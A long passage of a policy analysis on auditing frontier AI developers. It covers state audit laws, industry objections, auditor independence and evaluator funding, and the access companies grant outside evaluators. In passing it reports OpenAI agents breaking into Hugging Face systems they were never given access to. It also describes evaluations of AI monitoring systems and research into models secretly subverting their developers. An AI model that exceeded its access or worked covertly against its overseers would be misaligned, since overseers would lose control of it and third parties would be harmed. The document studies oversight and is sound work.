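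They would rather invest in resilience, preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, track dangerous materials, and help hospitals and power grids find software flaws before attackers do. These defences work even against someone using a stolen or foreign model that no auditor has examined. Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, notes that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could use these tools, and they became an important part of cyber defence.

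The same essay lists auditing among the measures that both sides of the debate could support. Its objection to restrictions on what companies may build or release applies to a pause, but hardly at all to an Illinois-style audit.

The journalist Derek Thompson, whose writing prompted the follow-up, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers did not expect. The Hugging Face break-in also weakens the argument that AI must earn people's trust before it can do serious damage, because nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to the systems they attacked.

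Building resilience also takes time and money. Narayanan and Kapoor see an advantage in AI companies not bearing the cost, but hospitals, schools and taxpayers would have to pay instead. They also concede that the American government has so far done little to build resilience.

### Whether compulsory audits are premature

Several trade associations opposed the Illinois audit duty, arguing that nobody yet knew how to carry it out. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act OPPOSITION TESTIMONY*, Bos (2026) told legislators on behalf of NetChoice, one of these associations, that AI safety audits had no agreed standards or methods and no system for certifying auditors. She asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would count as reasonable, or only 0.01%. Without an answer in the law, she argued, an auditor could not certify compliance and the audit would become "theater".

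CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) urged Governor Pritzker to follow Virginia, which has ordered a study of whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license verifiers. The Consumer Technology Association wanted Illinois to wait for results from California and New York.

An unreliable audit could do harm if people trusted it too much. Suppose two of ten developers have dangerously weak safeguards, and an audit catches one of them and passes the other nine developers. One in nine of those that passed, or about 11%, still has weak safeguards, compared with 20% of developers before the audit. That result helps a regulator who knows how limited the audit is, but a hospital that took a pass as proof of safety might drop its own precautions and end up worse off.

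Outside industry, Ajeya Cotra of METR also thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI risk, although she wants companies to reveal more evidence.

Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The first audits are not due until 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the trade groups' argument weak.

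This objection is weak against Illinois's compliance audit, which seldom requires auditors to judge what level of risk is reasonable. It is much stronger against the FRONTIER Act's safety assessments, which would require that judgment. A feasibility study could help define the standards, but it would not train auditors, and audit firms have little reason to hire them before customers need the service.

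### Costs for small companies and open models

Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups, called the Illinois audit an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). But the duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so most startups are exempt. OpenAI made this point when it testified for the bill.

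Some critics suspect that large AI companies welcome regulation because it holds back their competitors. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture" when Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but they would have to pay for the audits and their smaller rivals would not, so the bill seems unlikely to give them an advantage over those rivals.

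The concern is stronger for companies above the threshold. An audit that costs $5 million would take 1% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but 0.01% if it earns $50 billion. More companies may also reach the threshold for computing power. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026. Small developers would then be exempt only if their revenue stayed below the revenue threshold, which legislators could lower.

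Industry groups also object to following different rules in each state. CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The differences are small so far for frontier developers because Illinois and New York largely copied California.

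Developers who release their models' weights for anyone to download cannot monitor how people use the models or take them back. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against making developers responsible for uses they cannot foresee. An audit of the developer's own conduct avoids assigning that responsibility, but a pause could stop the release altogether. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, customers would have to stay with advanced models already on the market, many of them from the largest companies.

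Open models let outside researchers study AI and help defenders use it. But nobody can recall them, which is a good reason to test them thoroughly before release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open release might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise policymakers to be ready to change course.

### Competition with China

Days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called the industry's warnings "a hoax" and said he wanted to keep America ahead of China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports his claims that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails could cost the country its lead. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI. He had agreed to a channel with China for handling AI incidents but had not wanted even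 that, "because we're leading", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

President Trump's administration has been trying to stop state regulation of AI since December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois adopted its audit law despite the administration's strong opposition.

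The competition argument is strong against a pause that China does not join but much weaker against an audit, because the company can keep training models while the auditor works. Even if each audit delayed a release by two weeks, the delay would not grow from year to year. An audit could also protect the American lead by finding security weaknesses before someone steals a model. Illinois's law covers Chinese companies too, if they are large enough and people in the state can use their models, although Illinois would have trouble enforcing it abroad.

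The administration's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with its argument. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Still, that many chips could help Chinese developers far more than a yearly audit would slow American ones.

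Trump has since become more willing to accept outside checks. After the voluntary White House Accord, his new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said the companies in the accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Their boards would aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

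### Liability after harm

Sacks argued that companies worried about their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they already had a selfish reason to do so, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Unlike an audit, liability can compensate victims. It also covers harms that nobody thought to include in a safety framework, and it lets companies find the cheapest effective precautions. In November, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules, but it also called for incident reporting and a government power to halt dangerous releases.

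Victims may struggle to prove that a model caused their loss, especially if an attacker used several models and some skill of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful technology.

Liability is least effective when the damage is more than the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 million. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be worth its price to society but not to the company. An auditor could report the missing safeguard before anyone was hurt, but someone would still have to make the company install it.

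### Testing by government

Under an order Trump signed in June 2026, companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and they don't depend on the company for fees. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

Unlike a private auditor, a government can also ban a model because of what it learns. That same June, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because no federal law dealt specifically with AI safety, according to The Straits Times. But leaving such decisions to officials without clear rules is dangerous, because a president could use the same power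 against a company he disliked.

Testing a model reveals little about its developer's conduct. Voluntary testing also excludes any company that declines, and the thoroughness of the tests may depend on how seriously the president takes the risk.

### Rules for each industry

Some critics of AI-specific laws would rather use the tools that governments already have. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali compares AI to an older industrial supply chain. When railroads controlled 90% of coal transport, states and Congress regulated their prices. He would apply similar rules to cloud computing to stop Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have about two-thirds of the market, from shutting out competitors.

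Sector regulators can also judge an AI system where people use it. A medical regulator can check whether a diagnostic tool works on a hospital's patients, which an auditor at the developer's office cannot do. Clear rules can even help a technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite small drones, which became much more common after the Federal Aviation Administration set rules for them in 2016.

These regulators would have little to do with a model that a developer was still testing or using only for its own research. A hospital regulator could make hospitals harder to attack, but it would have no reason to inspect the AI company whose agents might attack them.

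### Self-governance by companies

House Speaker Mike Johnson says AI companies have "an obvious corporate responsibility" to make their products safe. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that they already have strong incentives to do so. According to *The AI safety debate* in The Indian Express, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. OpenAI also postponed a model in September after its researchers raised concerns.

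A company that checks its own models can act on a warning the same day and keep its secrets, whereas an outside auditor might take weeks to reach a conclusion. But outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the company ignored, and it has an incentive to prevent only the harm it expects to pay for. OpenAI released Astra although testers could not tell whether it was safe, which shows that the same company can be cautious with one model and not with another.

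Elon Musk has proposed that developers review rivals' models before release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-wide standards body to test them (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Rival developers have expertise that few auditors can match. But a reviewer from a competing company would gain from delaying the release, or might review the model leniently in the hope of the same treatment later. A standards body with its own staff would reduce both problems, provided the companies it tested did not control its budget.

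## Who is qualified to audit, and what keeps them independent

An auditor of an AI developer needs enough expertise to find a problem and enough independence to report it. Few people in frontier AI have both, because most of them learned to train and test advanced models at the companies that build them. Former employees may still own shares in the company or hope to return, while people who have never worked in the industry may not recognise a badly designed test.

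### What the rules require of auditors

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Under the text the General Assembly passed, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make payment depend on the result. The audit report must name everyone who worked on it and describe their conflicts of interest.

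The Act doesn't define "financial interest". It also sets no waiting period for former employees, so an engineer could leave a developer and help audit it the next month. The auditor needs no approval from the state or a professional body.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI systems. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the standard's central rule, that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators also disclose possible conflicts of interest and answer a checklist.

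| | Illinois Act | California's AB 1405 | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Industry standard |
| Expertise | Demonstrated competence, with access to frontier safety specialists | The audit team must together have the skills for the job | Sets conditions for an evaluation, not qualifications for evaluators |
| Financial independence | No financial interest between auditor and developer; pay cannot depend on the result | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence; reasonable fees allowed | No control by the company under evaluation; disclosure of other conflicts |
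| Waiting period before an audit | None | 12 months for people who worked on the subject of the audit | None; the checklist asks only about simultaneous employment |
| Waiting period after an audit | None | None, but no job talks during the audit | None in the employment check |
| Accreditation | None | Registration, without a test of competence | None |

### How California's AB 1405 works

The law applies only to "covered" audits, which the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires would seem to count. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon probably would not, if the developer commissioned the test for its own information. Much of what specialist evaluators do today could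 therefore continue without registration.

To register, an auditor tells the Government Operations Agency which laws it audits under, what certifications it holds and what services it offers. It also submits a standard operating procedure that states the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a registration number and a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. The Act does not require the agency to test applicants' competence before registering them, although the agency may adopt further professional standards later.

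Under the Act, registered auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few are available for frontier AI. Their report to the company must cover what they examined, what they found, how the company could fix each fault, and any important evidence or access they lacked. They must keep their supporting documents for ten years, but the Act doesn't require them to publish the report or send it to the state.

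An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not assess its own work, such as a monitoring system it designed for the same client.

Under the 12-month rule, an auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, during the previous year, that person worked for the company and had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit. Someone who ran a developer's biological weapons tests until June could not audit those tests until the following June, but a former colleague from the sales department could audit them immediately. The rule applies to individuals, so an audit firm that employs the former test leader could still accept the job and assign other people.

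The Act bars people working on an audit from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the audited company, but they may do so the day after the audit ends. This weakens the rule, because an auditor who hopes to apply next month has much the same reason to be lenient as one already in talks. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months. The California State Assembly's committee analysis, *AB 1405*, describes amendments to restrict these moves further, but the final Act has no waiting period.

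Licensed accountants must register too, but the Act lets them follow their own profession's rules in place of many of its requirements. The Act treats them as meeting its independence standards, including the 12-month rule, if they comply with California's accountancy law and the professional standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Their reports meet the Act's content requirements on the same condition, as long as they also cover the subjects the Act requires. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the Act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

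This arrangement makes sense for independence, because accountants have dealt with conflicts of interest for decades and can lose their licence over them. It makes less sense for expertise, because accountants follow a general professional duty of competence instead of the Act's own rule, which requires any specialist knowledge the particular audit needs.

The main penalty for other auditors is removal from the registry, after notice and a chance to correct the problem. The agency can also refer a case to the attorney general. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish their employees for doing so.

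Under an order from the Governor of California, the state's auditor registry must open by 1 December 2027. Mondaq's legal guide gives that date in one place and 1 May 2027 in another, but 1 May is the deadline for the criteria for IVOs, the state's optional higher grade of auditor. AB 1405 had allowed until 1 January 2029 for the registry to open. Registration still becomes compulsory on that date, so auditors will have at least 13 months in which they can register but don't have to.

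Fees may determine who registers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The agency can set fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it might deter a small non-profit.

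### Who does the work now

Specialist evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have the most experience in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and deception. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. Their researchers can design a new test when an old one becomes too easy for models. METR's staff could also see why Anthropic's February survey could not support the company's conclusion, which a general auditor might have missed. These groups have less practice in routine audit work, such as sampling approval records across a large company. They also have little bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

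Government institutes can combine classified knowledge with methods shared between countries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects such institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network began in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes. It now focuses on the science of measuring AI and publishes guidance for third-party evaluators. Government institutes are less suited to issuing a yearly opinion on a company's conduct, because few have the legal power to demand its records.

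Accounting and consulting firms can send large teams and know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. They could do much of an Illinois audit, which mostly concerns records and controls. But most of their staff have never tested a frontier model, and the firms often sell other services to the companies they would audit.

Security firms are the natural choice to test whether an outsider or a dishonest employee could steal a model's weights. They attack networks for a living, so they don't have to rely on a company's description of its defences, but that experience doesn't prepare them to judge whether a model is hiding its aims.

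No single type of organisation can yet audit a whole developer. A team drawn from several types could, with a lead auditor who signs the report. But the lead auditor would have to rely on specialists whose work it might not understand well enough to question.

### How many qualified auditors there are

Nobody has published a reliable count of people qualified to audit AI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's figures of more than 20,000 people working on human-level AI and fewer than 200 focused on AI safety. The second figure looks low, since the leading developers have their own safety teams, and most safety researchers are not auditors anyway.

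The amount of work an audit takes is a better guide to how many auditors are needed. METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, or 44 researcher-weeks, and mainly addressed one question. Separate investigations of that depth at five developers every year, one each on cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, would take 880 researcher-weeks, or about 20 people working full-time for 44 weeks a year. Doing this every six months, as the FRONTIER Act would require for the largest developers, would take about 40 people.

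Those numbers are small compared with the workforce of even one frontier developer. But the people would be hard to find, because each would need rare skills, few disqualifying ties and a willingness to work for less than a developer would pay. Demand is also rising suddenly, because the companies in the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. Several of them may be approaching the same small groups.

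Accreditation would help buyers identify competent auditors, because an accreditor checks an auditor's competence before anyone relies on its reports. Neither Illinois nor AB 1405 requires such a check. An accreditor could not simply set an exam, because experts disagree about the right answers. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted by NPR, thinks people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively.

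Accreditors test medical laboratories by sending them samples whose contents the accreditors already know and checking the laboratories' answers. An accreditor of AI auditors could similarly train a model to have a hidden fault and see which auditors find it. This would test auditors' skill instead of their paperwork, although a planted fault might be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

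### The Gujarat experiment

A competent auditor may still slant its findings to keep a client. The best experimental evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Some plants there had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

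- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

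Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. That suggests the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. The regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure, so a truthful report gave these plants a reason to clean up.

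The plants in the new system got all the main changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. It does not prove, for example, that central payment alone makes auditors honest. A fixed fee might achieve little if auditors knew that nobody would check their work.

For AI compliance audits, a public agency could assign the auditors, as California's November report suggests, and pay them from a common fund. A second team could then recheck a sample of their findings against the company's records.

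Assessments of catastrophic risk are harder to recheck than chimney emissions, which a second team can measure again with a probe. If a second team disagreed with the first about catastrophic risk, the agency might not know which was right. Paying auditors for accuracy would be riskier still, because they might earn more by predicting what the second team would say than by reporting their own judgment.

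Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of auditors. If only three organisations could assess biological weapons risk and one had a conflict of interest, the agency would have only two to choose from. A developer could guess which it would get and try to win over both.

### Enron and the overseer of American auditors

Financial auditing has a longer record. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for consulting and other services. A strict audit would have put both sums at risk. Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, after hiding large debts from investors in accounts that Andersen had approved.

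In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their standards, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies. The Act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. It put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and it barred a firm from auditing a company for a year if a member of its audit team left to become that company's chief executive or finance chief.

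American companies still choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that Gujarat's experiment removed. The American system relies on inspection instead, with mixed results. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. In those audits, the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence for part of it, though the accounts were not necessarily wrong. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

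The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, has also lost staff to the firms it inspects. In 2018, American prosecutors charged former PCAOB staff and partners at the accounting firm KPMG over leaks of confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had hired some of the staff and used the lists to improve the audits before inspectors arrived. The risk of such leaks would be greater with an AI overseer, since it would recruit from a much smaller group of experts.

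A PCAOB for AI would have fewer established standards to enforce. But lawmakers could ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit now, because such a ban doesn't require agreement on how to measure AI risk. AB 1405 comes closest to this ban with its general rule on business relationships, although it leaves the agency to decide which relationships break the rule.

### Accenture's work for Anthropic

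Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator raises the problem of auditor independence that Congress tried to address after Enron. Faculty, the consulting firm's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

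A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would fail that test. If its evaluators found a fault serious enough to delay a model, the finding could hurt a business that Accenture helps to run. Nobody has shown that this conflict of interest has affected its work, but an outsider who read a favourable report could not rule it out.

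There are practical reasons to choose Accenture. It has far more staff than any specialist non-profit, and its experience with large organisations should help it examine procedures and controls. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money. Those pilots would be a useful comparison if the non-profits examined the same questions as Accenture.

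It is unclear whether the law would prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic. Illinois bars a financial interest between auditor and developer, but a court might read that as covering only shares and loans. California's AB 1405 has a wider rule that mentions business relationships, so Accenture would probably find it harder to carry out a covered audit of Anthropic there.

### Criticism of evaluators' funding

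Evaluators that take no fees can still have financial ties to the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members and found a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the forum's members, previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity that funds AI safety.

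METR, for example, is funded by donations, including from foundations, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. One donor is Schmidt Sciences, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy, and Google is one of the companies METR has assessed. AI companies have also given METR free access to their models.

Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks many people would, and asks how they would react if oil company investors funded the charities behind a supposedly independent environmental inspector. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that public trust depends on the structure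 as well as individual conduct.

He is right that a non-profit's legal status doesn't make it independent. But the pattern doesn't show which way evaluators lean. A donor with shares in an AI company may want a reassuring report, while a donor who fears human extinction may want an alarming one. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic over its February and August reports are some evidence against simple capture, but they don't rule out a subtler effect, such as avoiding questions that would embarrass a donor.

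### Gaps in AEF-1

After that essay, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the only reply he reports. He found the standard full of gaps. He describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his sister his shares in the company he is evaluating, takes funding from his father's charity and negotiates a job with the company during the evaluation. The checklist has no specific question that would reveal any of this.

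One person on METR's recent assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks but still answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. AB 1405 would forbid such talks during a covered audit. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI also worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist didn't mention his old job. California's 12-month rule would exclude him from a covered audit only if that job had involved the subject of the audit.

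Bak-Coleman also points to Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Illinois's ban wouldn't either, because it covers only ties between an auditor and the developer it audits. As Bak-Coleman accepts, the investment doesn't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but an assessor partly owned by a developer's rival could see secrets that would be very valuable to that rival.

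Medicine and science already have rules that address several of these problems. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on recommendations those ties affect. AEF-1 could easily include a disclosure rule like the first. It would exclude nobody, so the shortage of evaluators is no reason to omit it. A rule like the second would let a former OpenAI employee explain how a system works while colleagues without such ties wrote the conclusions.

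### Who should pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and asked who would pay evaluators. Each possible funder would have a different kind of influence over them.

| Who pays | Who would usually choose the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under audit | The developer | Money is available at once | A strict auditor may lose the client |
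| A levy on all developers | A public agency or separate fund | No single developer can withhold the fee | The industry may try to control the fund |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses an insured danger | Little interest in damage above the policy limit |
| The state | A public agency | No commercial ties to developers | Budgets and priorities change with governments |
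| Charitable donors | Usually the evaluator decides what to examine | Can study questions that no customer would pay for | Funding is unpredictable, and donors may have interests of their own |

Having the developer pay the auditor is the easiest arrangement, but evidence from Gujarat and Enron suggests it is also the least trustworthy. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result makes it safer. A fixed term of, say, three years would also prevent the developer from dropping a strict auditor until the contract was nearly over.

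Insurers have a good record in some fields. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories when it began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, because they paid for the fires that bad equipment caused. They also had many fires to learn from. AI insurers have no comparable history of catastrophes, and a policy would cover only a small part of the losses from the worst ones. Their inspections would probably be more useful against data leaks and software failures than against biological weapons.

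Donations paid for much of the early evaluation work, and they allow an evaluator to turn down company money. METR recently assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations are too unpredictable and small to support the field. It proposes that frontier companies pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and make the first contribution.

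A pool would stop any one company from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee. The Forum is a weak choice to start it because the developers it represents could still agree to favour lenient evaluators. A compulsory levy run by a public agency would be closer to what worked in Gujarat. If 40 evaluators cost $500,000 a year each, including computing and overheads, the total would be $20 million a year, or 0.1% of the revenue of one company earning $20 billion. Large-scale testing could cost several times that and still be affordable.

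The state could pay instead, but taxpayers would bear a cost that the developers create, and a hostile government could end the audits by cutting the budget. A levy with its own legal basis is harder to cut.

Under all of these arrangements, the developer still controls access. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to avoid offending it, no matter who pays for the evaluation. Bak-Coleman lists this among the problems that AEF-1 cannot solve, and only a legal right of access would solve it.

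## What companies let outside evaluators see and publish

An outside evaluator with no legal right of access has to negotiate with the company for everything it sees. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements with embedded evaluators. These agreements are the best evidence so far of what frontier developers will reveal when no law requires it.

Evaluators previously had less time and less freedom to publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR received each participating company's most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, work in its offices for six days,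 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They thought the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to study OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The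 evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR access similar to that of its own employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

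The ban on seeing customer data is easy to defend, because customers never agreed to share it with METR. But METR is also barred from seeing the model's architecture, which could affect its conclusions. A network that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text would be harder to monitor. METR might notice the effects in the model's behaviour but could not examine the design that caused them.

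Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. This improves on the terms of METR's review of the February Risk Report, when Anthropic did have a veto. The French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that the company will not be able to silence the evaluators. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

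Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. NDTV names no organisation in that tier. Anthropic's other partnerships, including one with Accenture, are at an early stage and come with less access and weaker publication rights than METR has.

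Anthropic can still block an outside report on biological weapons, one of the most serious dangers it asks outsiders to assess. A right to redact dangerous details would be enough to prevent misuse of the report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a different subject on different terms.

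Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to look for subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, Apollo will have access to selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged.

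METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

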